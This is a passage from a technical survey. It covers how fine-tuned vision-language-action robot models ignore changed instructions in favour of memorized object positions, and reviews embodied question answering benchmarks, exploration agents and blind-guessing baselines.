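| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

The three models in the π family changed course when the instruction changed, but they went to a remembered position regardless of what was now there. A simple test of language sensitivity would still count the change of course in their favour.

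These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, in which π0.5 usually went for the original object. The choice of scenes may explain part of the difference. Each target in LIBERO's Object suite stood at one of only two places in training, and Zhang and colleagues used only cases in which the old and new targets had different places. When the places are the same, an arm following the instruction shortcut also reaches the original object. Jiang and colleagues' percentages combine both kinds of case, so some of what looks like a scene shortcut in π0.5 may be an instruction shortcut.

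### Grounding that survives robot training

Zhang and colleagues next examined whether the models could still find the named object in the image. For each object, they measured the attention from the tokens of its name to the image patches that showed it, relative to the average patch. They compared PaliGemma, the vision-language model (VLM) on which all three π models are built, with each π model after general robot training and again after fine-tuning on LIBERO.

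In PaliGemma, attention followed an object when it moved, and this was still true in π0.5. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name that fell on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine objects, the correct image patches received 6.4 times the average attention in the finished π0.5, compared with 0.8 times in π0.

π0 and π0-FAST had already lost the ability before LIBERO, during general robot training. Physical Intelligence mixed web tasks such as locating objects into π0.5's training, which may have preserved the ability, but the models differ in other ways too. Lian and colleagues saw a broader loss in their own ordinary VLA, which could no longer hold a coherent conversation after robot training.

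Attention to a location doesn't by itself show that π0.5 uses that location. Its arm still went mostly to the old place, so the rest of the network might not use that information.

### Two routes from the words to the arm

The words can reach π0.5's movement network in two ways. In the first, the image tokens draw information from the instruction, and the movement tokens then draw information from the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues call this the grounding pathway because it first connects the object's name to the picture. In the direct pathway, the movement tokens draw on the instruction without going through the image tokens.

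The researchers blocked each pathway in turn by masking the attention between the relevant tokens in every layer, while keeping the images and the instruction the same. They used scenes in which the named object had moved, and counted more strictly than before by excluding cases from two of the five tasks. In those cases, the object now stood where another task's target had stood in training, so the robot might have closed on it by chance.

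| Pathways in π0.5 | Episodes in which the gripper closed on the moved object |
|---|---|
| Both open | 29 of 200 |
| Grounding pathway blocked | 0 of 200 |
| Direct pathway blocked | 64 of 200 |
| Both blocked | 4 of 200 |

Blocking the grounding pathway removed every successful reach, so the link between the name and the picture was already steering the arm some of the time. Blocking the direct pathway more than doubled the number of successful reaches, so the same instruction was also pulling the arm towards the old place. Task success over all five tasks rose from 15 to 81 of 200 episodes. A repeat with 250 episodes per condition gave the same pattern, with 35 reaches when neither pathway was blocked, 0 when the grounding pathway was blocked and 71 when the direct pathway was blocked.

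Replacing information gives stronger evidence than removing it, so the researchers also gave the movement tokens a different instruction from the one the image tokens read. In a task with orange juice, the movement tokens read an instruction about another object. The gripper then closed at that object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, which never happened when the movement tokens read the original instruction or none. In a second task, with alphabet soup, the substitute instruction stopped the arm from going to the soup's old place but didn't send it to the place of the object it named. The direct pathway therefore doesn't always carry a memorized position strongly enough to decide the movement.

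An ordinary test can't reveal this conflict. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, because the object was in its remembered place. Training on such scenes doesn't push a network to rely on either the remembered place or the actual one. π0, whose name attention had already stopped following objects, never reached for the moved object under the strict count when either pathway was blocked.

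### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

These results suggest a correction that needs no further training. It changes the direction v that π0.5's network predicts at each step of flow matching. Zhang and colleagues' method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, computes v three times at each step and combines the results:

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

Here v_g measures the grounding pathway's contribution. It is the difference between v and the direction predicted when the main camera's image tokens have no access to the object names. The direct pathway's contribution, v_d, is the difference between v and the direction predicted when the movement tokens have no access to the instruction. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the grounding pathway's contribution and removes the direct pathway's.

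Suppose a mug stood at −0.40 on the sideways scale in training and now stands at 0.30, and the noise starts at 0.80. The correct direction is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. The ordinary network predicts −1.10, which would take the gripper to −0.30, near the mug's old position. With the names hidden from the image tokens, it predicts −1.16, so the contribution from grounding, v_g, is 0.06, a small shift toward the mug. With the direct pathway blocked, it predicts −0.80, so that pathway's contribution, v_d, is −0.30. The corrected direction is −1.10 + 5 × 0.06 − (−0.30) = −0.50, which takes the gripper to the mug.

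Fang and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler kind of guidance, which predicts the movement once with the whole instruction and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's rate of touching the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and to 46.3% when a separately trained model supplied the prediction without instructions. On real robots, the version with the separate model improved task success by 17.2 percentage points on average.

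Exaggerating the whole instruction also exaggerates any shortcut it triggers. When Zhang and colleagues tested the simpler method, π0.5 reached for a moved can of alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

Separating the pathways worked better on moved objects. Over 500 episodes in LIBERO-PRO's altered Object suite, the arm reached the moved target 52.6% of the time, up from 22.0%, and completed the task 40.8% of the time, up from 16.6%. It reached the target in 153 more episodes and still reached it in every episode where it had before. Some of these episodes overlapped with those used to choose a and b. On the 280 that shared neither a task nor a starting state with them, reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%, so the overlap does not explain most of the gain. Success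 on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%, and each prediction took about 50% longer.

The method can only amplify a link that the network already has. It didn't help π0.5 with a bottle of BBQ sauce, whose name didn't draw the model's attention to the bottle, and it raised π0's reaches only from 0 to 6 of 500. Jiang and colleagues happened to use BBQ sauce as their example of attention that stays on the old target, so that example probably shows π0.5 at its weakest.

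Even a better direction is not always enough for the robot to complete its task. For targets that had moved more than 30 cm, the method raised how often the robot reached them from 24% to 50%. When the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, the robot reached the object 81% of the time but completed the task only 18% of the time.

### When several tasks share a scene

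Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, so that the robot needs the words to know which task to do. Guo and colleagues built such a dataset, RoboFollow, whose 75 training tasks share six starting scenes, most with 16 tasks each. The dataset's entropy is about 3.8 bits, compared with an average of 0.9 for LIBERO. The tasks cover spatial relations, properties such as colour and size, constraints on the arm's path, and simple logic such as "if A then do B".

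They fine-tuned nine models, including π0 and π0.5, and tested them at four levels:

- L0 repeats the training scenes and instructions.
- L1 keeps an instruction but swaps objects, so "the block to the right of the red ball" is somewhere else.
- L2 keeps the scene but combines familiar words in a new way, such as "red cube" for an object that training called "the rightmost cube".
- L3 changes both the scene and the instruction.

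All the movements needed at test time also occurred in training. Guo and colleagues scored the choice of target separately from the physical execution, so a robot that approached the right block and dropped it still earned credit for its choice. These are some of the scores for choosing correctly:

| Model and type of task | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
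| π0.5, spatial relations, empty instruction | 16.0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| π0, spatial relations | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% |
| π0.5, object properties | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |

The first two rows show that π0.5 needed the instruction even in the scenes it knew, so the ambiguous scenes prevented it from relying on the picture alone. But π0 failed completely when the objects changed places, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The training scenes had many tasks, but the objects moved by only 1 or 2 cm between demonstrations, so a network could learn each sentence as a label for one fixed movement. This shortcut can persist in ambiguous scenes until the objects' positions vary too. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested training with more varied layouts.

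A VLM that understands the scene better didn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues wrote 20 questions about the objects in one scene. PaliGemma answered one correctly, the fine-tuned π0.5 answered three, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer VLM, answered 19. But when they built a VLA on Qwen3-VL-4B, it chose the right target only 6.3% of the time at L1. When they added questions about images to its training to preserve its understanding, it scored between 0% and 3.5%.

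The researchers also ran a small test of π0.5 on a real robot. The model succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 at new ones. The two sets contain different tasks, so some of the drop may be due to task difficulty rather than wording.

### Remedies in training

One way to make robots act on their instructions is to add training examples in which the same picture leads to different movements, depending on the instruction. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without collecting more recordings. Suppose a recording shows a wheeled robot turning right towards a hallway. A VLM proposes another instruction the robot could have followed at that point, such as going to the door on the left, and a matching simple command, "turn left". A separate small network, trained only on such simple commands, generates the movement. The new instruction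 and movement are then added to the training data as an alternative ending to the recording.

The resulting VLA outperformed one trained on the original data by 27% in navigation tests, which used 27 instructions in three environments. Glossop and colleagues say this doubled the success rate, so the figure is presumably in percentage points. They also report a 27% gain for a robot arm on tasks with distracting objects. The added movements are short, and the data contain no images of what the robot would have seen after taking the other path.

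Lian and colleagues changed the training objective instead, which lets them use existing recordings. Their method, LangForce, trains the network to predict movements both with and without the instruction. It adds a reward based on

log [π(a | v, ℓ) ÷ p(a | v)]

where π is the probability of the action a given the picture and the instruction, and p is its probability given the picture alone. If the instruction makes the demonstrated action four times as likely, the natural logarithm is 1.39. If it makes no difference, the value is 0. In practice, the method estimates this quantity from how well the network can predict the instruction's words.

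The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks different from the training recordings. In a real-world test of picking up four kinds of vegetable, it raised successes from 71 to 97 of 120. On RoboFollow's object-property tasks, however, Guo and colleagues found no improvement. At L2, the score for choosing the right target was 18.6% with the method and 31.1% for the same architecture without it. This is consistent with the method's purpose. It discourages reliance on the picture alone, which RoboFollow's scenes already prevent, but does not directly prevent memorizing a movement for each sentence.

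More training data of the same kind also helped only a little. Doubling the demonstrations per task raised π0.5's L2 score in the object-property tasks from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings per instruction instead of one raised the L3 score from 41.5% to 53.0% but left L2 almost unchanged.

Of the methods Zhang and colleagues compared on moved objects, the trained method RSS did best on the altered Object suite, with a reaching rate of 78.8% and a success rate of 54.8%. Another trained method, APT, raised the average rate of reaching newly named objects from 44.6% to 50.1% but lowered the rate for moved objects from 62.6% to 54.9%. A test that changed only the instruction would not have detected the decline.

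### From fine-tuned models to general ones

All of these tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow set of demonstrations. LIBERO has ten tasks per suite, and its targets stay in nearly the same places, so a model can score almost perfectly by memorizing positions. The results are good evidence of what such fine-tuning produces, but weaker evidence of what a VLA can do before it. For example, π0.5 kept most of its attention to object names after general robot training, and the shortcut appeared in the version fine-tuned on LIBERO.

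More varied training may reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues note that Physical Intelligence has reported stronger instruction following in π0.7, π0.5's successor, after training it on more diverse data with more detailed instructions. Physical Intelligence used different tests, so its results don't show how π0.7 would respond to a moved or renamed target in a LIBERO scene. The failure also occurs on real robots, not only in simulators, but those robots had also been fine-tuned on a few scenes.

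A general model that calls movement skills, such as GPT-6 Astra in HomeBody, has fewer ways to take these shortcuts. Astra had no demonstrated position in the test kitchen to return to. The instruction also never reaches the software that moves the arm, so there is no direct pathway from words to movement like the one that misled π0.5. Astra may still rely on where such objects usually are. Moving or renaming the target would test for this too.

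The results for fine-tuned models matter most when someone adapts a large VLA to a particular place. A company that records a few dozen demonstrations of each task in a customer's kitchen, with the mugs always on the same shelf, would recreate the conditions of LIBERO. The robot might then work well at first but fail once someone moves the mugs.

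## How agents explore a place to answer a question

In embodied question answering (EQA), a robot explores a place to answer a question about it. Asked "Is there milk on the kitchen counter?", a household robot has to work out where the kitchen might be, go there, look along the counter and decide whether it has seen enough to answer. It also has to match the words in the question to the right objects, since a robot that takes the dining table for the counter will answer about the wrong surface. Because the robot chooses where to look, a wrong answer can come from looking in the wrong place as well as from misreading an image.

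### Questions about simulated houses

*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced the task. The agent starts at a random place in a simulated house and receives a question such as "What color is the car?" It sees through a single camera, can step in four directions or turn, and has no map. It stops and answers when it decides it has seen what it needs. The car may be in a garage on the far side of the house, so the agent benefits from knowing where people usually keep cars.

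Each house had about eight rooms and 54 different objects. A program generated the questions from templates. For "What room is the … located in?", it listed every object in a house, kept the ones that occurred only once, and looked up the room for each. This gave exact answers and ruled out ambiguous questions, such as one about a kettle in a house with two. The first version of the dataset had four types of question: an object's room, its colour, its colour when the question also named the room, and what was on, above, below or next to it. Each question had one target object, so the researchers could compute the shortest path to it and train the agent to imitate that path. They then rewarded the agent for correct answers.

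Das and colleagues used "grounding" in an unusual sense, to mean linking a word to a sequence of actions instead of to pixels. For their agent, "garage" means heading for the outside of the house, where the car usually is. An agent could learn this link perfectly for one style of house and still walk the wrong way in another.

### A recorded walk or a new search

An agent in smart glasses goes where the wearer walks. *Episodic Memory Question Answering* (2022) pointed out that such an assistant has to build a memory it can use to answer many questions, whereas EQA research had treated every question as the start of a new exploration.

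*OpenEQA* (Majumdar, Ajay and colleagues, 2024) combines both situations in one benchmark. People watched a tour of a real home or office and wrote questions they might ask an assistant, along with the answers. Two other people checked each question and discarded it if it was ambiguous or unanswerable. This left 1,636 questions about more than 180 places, in seven categories that include recognizing objects, finding them, judging their state and reasoning about space.

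In OpenEQA's recorded-walk setting, the agent answers from the pictures taken on the tour. In the exploring setting, it starts where the tour started and moves through a three-dimensional scan of the home. The 557 questions about scanned homes appear in both settings, which lets researchers compare them. Exploring agents only have to move and look, and no question requires them to open a fridge, for example.

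### Grading the answer and the route

"Yes", "Yes, one carton" and "There's some next to the toaster" could all be right answers to the question about milk. OpenEQA therefore has a language model compare the agent's answer with the human one and give it a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right). The benchmark's main score, LLM-Match, rescales these marks and averages them over the N questions:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × 100%

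A second score, for exploring agents, discounts answers that took a long route:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ − 1)/4 × lᵢ/max(pᵢ, lᵢ) × 100%

Here pᵢ is the number of steps the agent took, and lᵢ is the number of steps in a reference route that shows enough to answer the question. Suppose an agent answers three questions:

| Question | Mark | Credit | Agent's steps | Reference steps | Credit after discount |
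|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there milk on the kitchen counter? | 5 | 1 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Where is the toaster? | 4 | 0.75 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| What colour is the sofa? | 1 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Its correctness score is 1.75/3, or 58.3%, and its path-discounted score is 1.25/3, or 41.7%. The agent found the milk by a route twice as long as the reference and lost half its credit for that question. It found the toaster by a shorter route but gained nothing extra, because the ratio cannot exceed 1. (Majumdar and colleagues say that scores above 100% are possible, but their formula doesn't allow them.)

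The automatic grader, GPT-4, agrees well with people. Majumdar and colleagues had four people mark 300 answers without knowing where the answers came from. GPT-4's marks had a rank correlation of 0.909 with the human marks, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 between the human graders. Weaker graders, such as GPT-3.5, had correlations below 0.7.

Neither score shows whether the agent saw the milk. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this gap in *Answering Without Arriving*. The path-discounted score even favours guessing, because an agent that answers without taking a step never has a longer route than the reference and so loses no credit.

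### Nearly blind in 2024

Majumdar and colleagues tested several ways of giving a model what the agent had seen. One was to caption the pictures for a language model. Another was to write out a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in a place with their positions. A third was to give GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, up to 50 pictures directly.

| Method | Recorded walk | Exploring | Exploring, discounted for path |
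|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question only | 33.5% | 35.5% | not reported |
| GPT-4 with captions | 43.6% | 38.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 with a scene graph | 36.5% | 34.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4V with pictures | 49.6% | 41.8% | 7.5% |
| People | 86.8% | 85.1% | not reported |

The first column covers all 1,636 questions and the other two cover the 557 about scanned homes, except that Majumdar and colleagues tested GPT-4V on a sample of 500 from the full set. When exploring, GPT-4V scored only about six points higher than GPT-4 did by guessing from the question. By the formula, GPT-4 would also have scored 35.5% in the last column if it had guessed without moving, nearly five times GPT-4V's score.

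These agents explored without considering the question. They kept visiting unexplored areas, then searched a long, mostly irrelevant record for the answer. Some of their score came from guesswork, because the researchers used the blind model's answer whenever an agent declined to give one.

The models did worst on spatial questions. Meta's 2024 announcement of the *OpenEQA* benchmark describes the best models as nearly "blind" on these questions, meaning that seeing the place gave them no significant advantage over a model that only read the question. When asked which room was directly behind a person sitting on the living room couch watching TV, for example, the models named rooms more or less at random. Majumdar and colleagues had expected help from scene graphs, which record where objects are, but agents with scene graphs did no better on these questions than agents with captions.

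### Looking for the milk

Later systems let the question guide the search. Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis (2026) describe one, HFLEX-EQA, in *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering*. They also ran it on a four-legged robot. Suppose that robot starts in a bedroom and receives the question about the milk.

As the robot moves, the system uses distances measured by its depth camera to build a map of the floor, divided into cells that are free, blocked or not yet seen. A frontier is a boundary between free and unseen space, where the robot could go to learn something new. The system gives each frontier a vector that summarizes how the map cells around it look. This vector can be compared with text, like CLIP's image vectors, so a doorway that opens onto a corridor should score highly against the word "hallway".

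The system also builds a scene graph with entries for rooms, objects and frontiers. For each room it stores key views, which are pictures that differ enough from the previous one in position, direction and content. Its rough floor plan lists the rooms and shows which ones connect, but doesn't include distances or the robot's position.

A VLM receives all of this and chooses one of three modes: explore a room it has found, look more closely at an object it has seen, or look for a kind of room it has not reached. Since the question is about a kitchen and the robot has seen only a bedroom, the model should choose to look for a kitchen.

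To pick a frontier, the system first weights each type of room that might come next by how near it is to a kitchen on the floor plan:

w(c) = exp(−d(c)) ÷ Σ exp(−d(c′))

where d(c) is the number of moves between rooms from a room of type c to the nearest kitchen. If the bedroom connects to a hallway one move from the kitchen and to a bathroom three moves from it, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Each frontier then gets a score:

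S = 0.35·T + 0.55·F + 0.1·A

T measures how closely the frontier matches phrases such as "doorway to a kitchen". F is the weighted average of the frontier's similarity to the possible next rooms, and A reflects the frontier's size.

Suppose the two doorways are the same size and A is 0.5. The hallway door has a T of 0.26 and similarities of 0.28 to "hallway" and 0.20 to "bathroom", so F is 0.27 and S is 0.29. The bathroom door has a T of 0.22 and similarities of 0.20 and 0.29 to the same words, so F is 0.21 and S is 0.24. The robot goes to the hallway.

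Once it has found the kitchen and recognized the counter, the VLM can ask for a closer look. The system samples standing positions around the counter and scores each one:

0.7 × (share of the object not hidden from there) + 0.3 × (share of it that fits in the picture)

A position that shows 90% of the counter, all within the picture, scores 0.93. A position behind the kitchen island that shows only half of it scores 0.65. The formula ignores lighting and viewing angle, so the milk could still be in glare from the higher-scoring position.

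After each move, the VLM can propose an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. The search ends when the confidence reaches 0.8 or the system runs out of planning steps. One clear picture of a carton on the counter is enough to justify a "yes", but justifying a "no" requires views of the whole counter, including the space behind the toaster. The threshold is the same for both answers, and the model estimates its own confidence, so how thoroughly the robot searches depends on whether that estimate accounts for what the robot has not yet seen.

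### What the agent keeps

An agent can't keep everything in view, so the questions it can answer later depend on how its memory is designed. A plain floor map is the most compact option, but *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) points out that it records where a robot can go and not what it saw there. For example, a robot could use the map to return to a counter, but not to recall that it saw milk there.

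3D-Mem, an earlier system, keeps selected snapshots. GraphEQA uses a scene graph with relevant pictures attached. *Gaussian Episodic Memory for Long-Term Spatiotemporal Reasoning* (2026) notes that all such systems fix the level of detail when they build the memory. A snapshot taken from the doorway may show a milk carton as a white speck, and a scene graph has no entry for the milk if the object detector didn't label it. An agent still in the house can go back for a better look, but smart glasses answering from a recording can't.

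HFLEX-EQA combines a graph with stored pictures. It compares each room's key views with the question and passes at most three per room to the VLM. Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis tested it on 108 OpenEQA questions about single-floor homes, both with a list of possible answers and without one. These are the results when all systems used Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro:

| System | Correct with answer choices | Correct without choices | Average route with choices |
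|---|---|---|---|
| HFLEX-EQA | 75.0% | 56.5% | 13.0 m |
| ExploreEQA | 54.6% | cannot answer this way | 24.0 m |
| GraphEQA | 46.3% | 39.8% | 4.7 m |

GraphEQA took the shortest routes, mainly because it stopped early. ExploreEQA, which uses the pictures to choose where to go and compares the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, travelled the farthest. Having answer choices raised HFLEX-EQA's score by 18.5 points, and by 30.6 points when it ran on GPT-5.5, so multiple-choice scores are weak evidence of how well a robot would answer a person's question without answer choices.

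Removing the floor plan lowered HFLEX-EQA's score with answer choices from 75.0% to 64.8%, a difference of 11 questions. When the researchers added the same plan to GraphEQA's prompt, its score fell slightly, to 43.5%. The plan seems to help when the software uses it to rank frontiers, and less when the VLM has to work out how to use it. The plan was also unusually good for an unfamiliar home, because the researchers derived it from the room labels that came with the scans. For the real building, they drew the plan by hand.

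Perfect object and room labels raised GraphEQA's score from 46.3% to 63.9%, but raised HFLEX-EQA's only from 75.0% to 79.6%. Many of GraphEQA's failures therefore began with a wrong label in the graph. HFLEX-EQA may be less sensitive to wrong labels because it can look more closely at an object before answering.

Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis report that a real robot answered all seven of their questions correctly. For one question, it travelled 48.6 metres to find that a microwave was white. When they replayed the recordings without the answer choices, the planner chose the same mode in 47 of 50 steps and the answers stayed correct. Strong artificial blur in the images led to more mistakes.

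### A model that edits its own map

HFLEX-EQA uses fixed rules to choose which pictures to keep, while *EmbodiedBrain* (November 2026) lets the VLM choose. At each step, the model receives the camera image and several overhead views of the reconstructed place, marked with the robot's past route and the locations it has noted. It can save or delete a picture, mark a location with a description, and revise a list of known and missing information. To move, it points to a spot on the map or the overhead view, and ordinary navigation software plans the path.

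For the question about milk, the model might mark the counter on the map, save a picture of the counter's left half and note that it still has to check the right half. When the next question arrives, the system clears these notes but keeps the map and a record of rooms and objects, so the robot can go straight to the kitchen.

The researchers tested EmbodiedBrain on four sets of questions, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On HM-EQA, the question set that came with ExploreEQA, it answered 77.6% correctly, compared with 74.1% for the next best system, QwenNav-8B. GraphEQA scored 63.5% and 3D-Mem 50.4%. Many of the older systems ran on older models, so the differences don't measure the value of the memory design alone. These scores also can't be compared with HFLEX-EQA's 63.2% on HM-EQA, which came from 114 questions about single-floor homes. EmbodiedBrain scored 53.8% on MT-HM3D, a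 harder set, and 61.9% on the question-answering part of EmbodiedEval, a broader benchmark for embodied agents.

EXPRESS-Bench scores answer quality and route efficiency separately. EmbodiedBrain beat QwenNav-8B by about one point on answers (78.8% to 77.7%) and by more than eight on efficiency (40.3% to 31.7%). How much of such a gain carries over to other benchmarks depends on how large the search is. *Prune Then Plan* (2026) reports that about 80% of EXPRESS-Bench's questions have their answer within 10 metres of the start, while none of OpenEQA's do. EmbodiedBrain has no published score on OpenEQA.

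When the researchers removed the stored pictures, accuracy on HM-EQA fell from 77.6% to 73.8%, so the model could still answer most questions without them. The form of the memory mattered more in household tasks that involve moving objects, where EmbodiedBrain succeeded 64.6% of the time with its notes drawn on the map and 52.8% with the notes stored as text. If a note says "the counter by the window" in text, the model has to work out where that is, which a mark on the map would show directly.

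In a manual review of 160 EmbodiedBrain failures, drawn equally from question answering, household tasks and two kinds of navigation, the agent had picked the wrong object or place in 38.8% of cases. In another 35.6%, it understood the goal but searched or planned badly and didn't reach the evidence. Linking words to the wrong objects or places therefore remains a leading cause of error for a system built on a current VLM, even with a map.

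### The scores of November 2026

*Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system with the strongest published results on OpenEQA's exploring questions. The researchers built it for a different task, finding glitches in virtual worlds, such as a lantern that changes colour while nobody is looking. Large models do this well but slowly, because they reread a growing record before each move. In this system, six copies of a small model explore instead, and a large model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, studies their recordings without moving through the world.

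The explorers are six copies of Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned on 2,599 recordings of Gemini 4 Argon searching for planted glitches. The researchers kept a recording only if the game engine's records confirmed the glitch and the evidence for it. The copies start from the same place and explore independently. The reviewer goes through each copy's recording and proposes findings, then compares the proposals from all six and discards those that the pictures don't support.

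Six small explorers together brought 91.1% of the glitches into view, compared with 72.3% for one and 88.7% for Gemini 4 Argon alone. If each small explorer had an independent 72.3% chance of seeing any given glitch, six would miss only about one in 2,200. They missed nearly one in eleven, so some places must be hard for all of them to reach. This is unsurprising, because they are copies of one model and start from the same point.

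For question answering, the explorers search in the same way and the reviewer answers the question from their recordings. Yang and colleagues gave the system no training on EQA. They tested it on 184 of OpenEQA's exploring questions, along with five large models that explored on their own with the same budget of 40 actions:

| Agent | All 184 questions | Spatial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, question only | 38.9% | 44.7% |
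| Muse Spark 1.3 | 67.8% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 77.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.0% | 64.5% |
| Six small explorers, reviewed by Gemini 4 Argon | 84.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.5% | 69.7% |

The top two are effectively tied, with one point between them out of a possible 736 (up to four per question after rescaling). On the glitch task, the small explorers and reviewer matched Gemini 4 Argon at less than a quarter of the cost, but Yang and colleagues do not report the cost for the questions.

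The blind score, which an agent gets without exploring, is the best evidence that the agents used what they saw. Gemini 4 Argon's blind score was 38.9%, only a little above the 35.5% that GPT-4 got in 2024 on the larger set, so guessing has hardly improved. Seeing the place raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 45.6 points, compared with about six for the best agent of 2024. The model had probably not memorized OpenEQA's published answers, since it would then have done well without exploring.

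The finding that seeing a place barely helps models answer spatial questions no longer holds. Gemini 4 Argon scored 25 points higher on these questions when it explored than when it guessed, and the small explorers with their reviewer scored 29 points higher. Spatial questions are still Gemini 4 Argon's weakest category. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 19 spatial questions, so one wrong answer changes a score by about five points, and the order of the models in the last column could easily change.

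The ranking depends partly on the software around each model. GPT-6 Astra ran inside OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 inside Anthropic's Claude Code, while the others received the tools directly. The choice of grader made little difference. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra regrade the answers, 91.3% of the marks stayed the same, no agent's score moved by as much as one point, and the order did not change.

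Gemini 4 Argon's score is close to the 85.1% that people achieved on OpenEQA's scanned homes, but the two scores are not directly comparable. People answered all 557 questions, while Yang and colleagues used only 184, and different graders may have marked the answers. People also watched a video of a finished tour, while the models had to choose where to look. The human score is not an upper limit either, since people can lose marks for sensible answers that differ from the reference. Still, the results suggest that the best agents now answer these questions about as well as people who have watched a tour, whereas in 2024 they scored less than half as much.

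### One view or a running count

A single picture can answer most of these questions. In the recorded-walk setting, finding that picture is often trivial. *SpatialMem* (2026) compared eight pictures that a three-dimensional memory selected for the question with eight spaced evenly along the walk. They scored 62.0% and 61.6% respectively, a small difference because most of the walks cover a single room and eight pictures are enough to show it. With only two pictures, selection raised the score by 2.6 points. A system can therefore do well on this test with hardly any memory. *eMEM* (2026) raises the related objection that one can't tell from a question such as "What colour is the chair?" which function of memory produced a right or wrong answer.

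Thompson's master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering through Computational Primitives* (2026), classifies questions by the minimum an agent must do to answer them. The easiest require only selection (finding the right view). Others require grouping neighbouring views, for example to describe a room's layout. The hardest require propagation (carrying a changing state forward through everything the agent has seen).

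"Is there milk on the kitchen counter?" is a selection question. Suppose instead that a robot sees someone put two cartons of milk in the fridge at nine, take one out at ten and add three at noon. Whenever the robot looks in the kitchen afterwards, the fridge is closed. If someone asks how many cartons are in the fridge, no picture shows all four, so the robot has to keep count across the three events. It also has to recognize that a carton on the table at eleven is the one taken out at ten.

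Thompson found that well-known EQA benchmarks mostly test selection from a single picture. To compare selection with propagation on the same material, he built Campus-Bench, which has questions of both kinds about three recordings of a campus, each several hours long. A leading model that accepts very long inputs did well on selection but very poorly on propagation. Because the recordings were the same, their length alone can't explain the difference.

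Earlier experiments by the same researcher suggest that counting objects is one source of the trouble. In *REM*, Thompson, Garcia-Lopez and Bisk (2025) generated sequences of up to 64 pictures from a camera that moved among coloured cones, spheres and blocks, and told the models how the camera had moved between pictures. On a sample of 154 questions, people averaged 97.8% and OpenAI's o3 averaged 80.1%. The model answered every left-or-right question correctly, but on counting questions with an answer of two or more, it was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for people.

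When o3 counted objects across a sequence of pictures, its answers were closer to the largest number of matching objects in any one picture than to the true total. This suggests that it was partly reporting the count from one view instead of adding up different objects from several. Some of the error came from perception, because o3 reported only about 65% of the objects on average even within single pictures. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may count better.

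The newest systems still struggle with things that change. The small explorers and their reviewer answered 84.4% of the questions about static homes, but they found only 22.5% of the glitches that involve change over time, such as an object that disappears while the agent looks away. Gemini 4 Argon alone found 20.0%. The explorers had got 87.5% of those objects into view, so failure to reach the right place doesn't explain the low score. To find these glitches, an agent has to compare what it sees now with what it saw earlier, without knowing in advance which object to watch.

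Thompson also had the long-input model build an organized memory of places and objects step by step, then search that memory to answer. This greatly improved its results on propagation and kept it competitive on selection. The model could evidently carry out the individual steps but did not reliably track the changes from the raw recording alone. A robot that noted "two cartons in, one out, three in" as it watched would only have to add up its notes, provided it had recognized the milk each time.

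## Whether an agent's answer rests on what it saw

In embodied question answering (EQA), an agent can answer correctly without finding the object or looking at it, because some answers are easy to guess. A robot that says "yes" when asked whether there is milk on the kitchen counter will often be right without entering the kitchen.

### Answers without exploring

In *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018) tested how well a model could answer questions without seeing the house. They used the first EQA data, which Das and colleagues had generated from templates. Their model averaged the vectors of the words in the question and passed the result to a linear classifier, which picked an answer. An even simpler method gave the most common answer to the same question in the training data. The table compares the simpler method with two agents that navigated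 to the object from different distances.

| System | Starting 10 steps away | 30 steps away | 50 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the data | 17.2% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Most common answer to the same question | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Das and colleagues' first agent | 50.2% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| The same group's later agent | 53.6% | 46.2% | 44.3% |

The classifier did better than the lookup. It beat both agents at every distance, except when the later agent started only ten steps away.

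Looking up the answer worked because all but 6 of the 933 test questions also appeared in the training data. The test houses were new, but people tend to furnish houses in similar ways. Das and colleagues had removed the most predictable questions, but many of the rest still had one especially common answer. For example, about half of the bathtubs in the data were grey.

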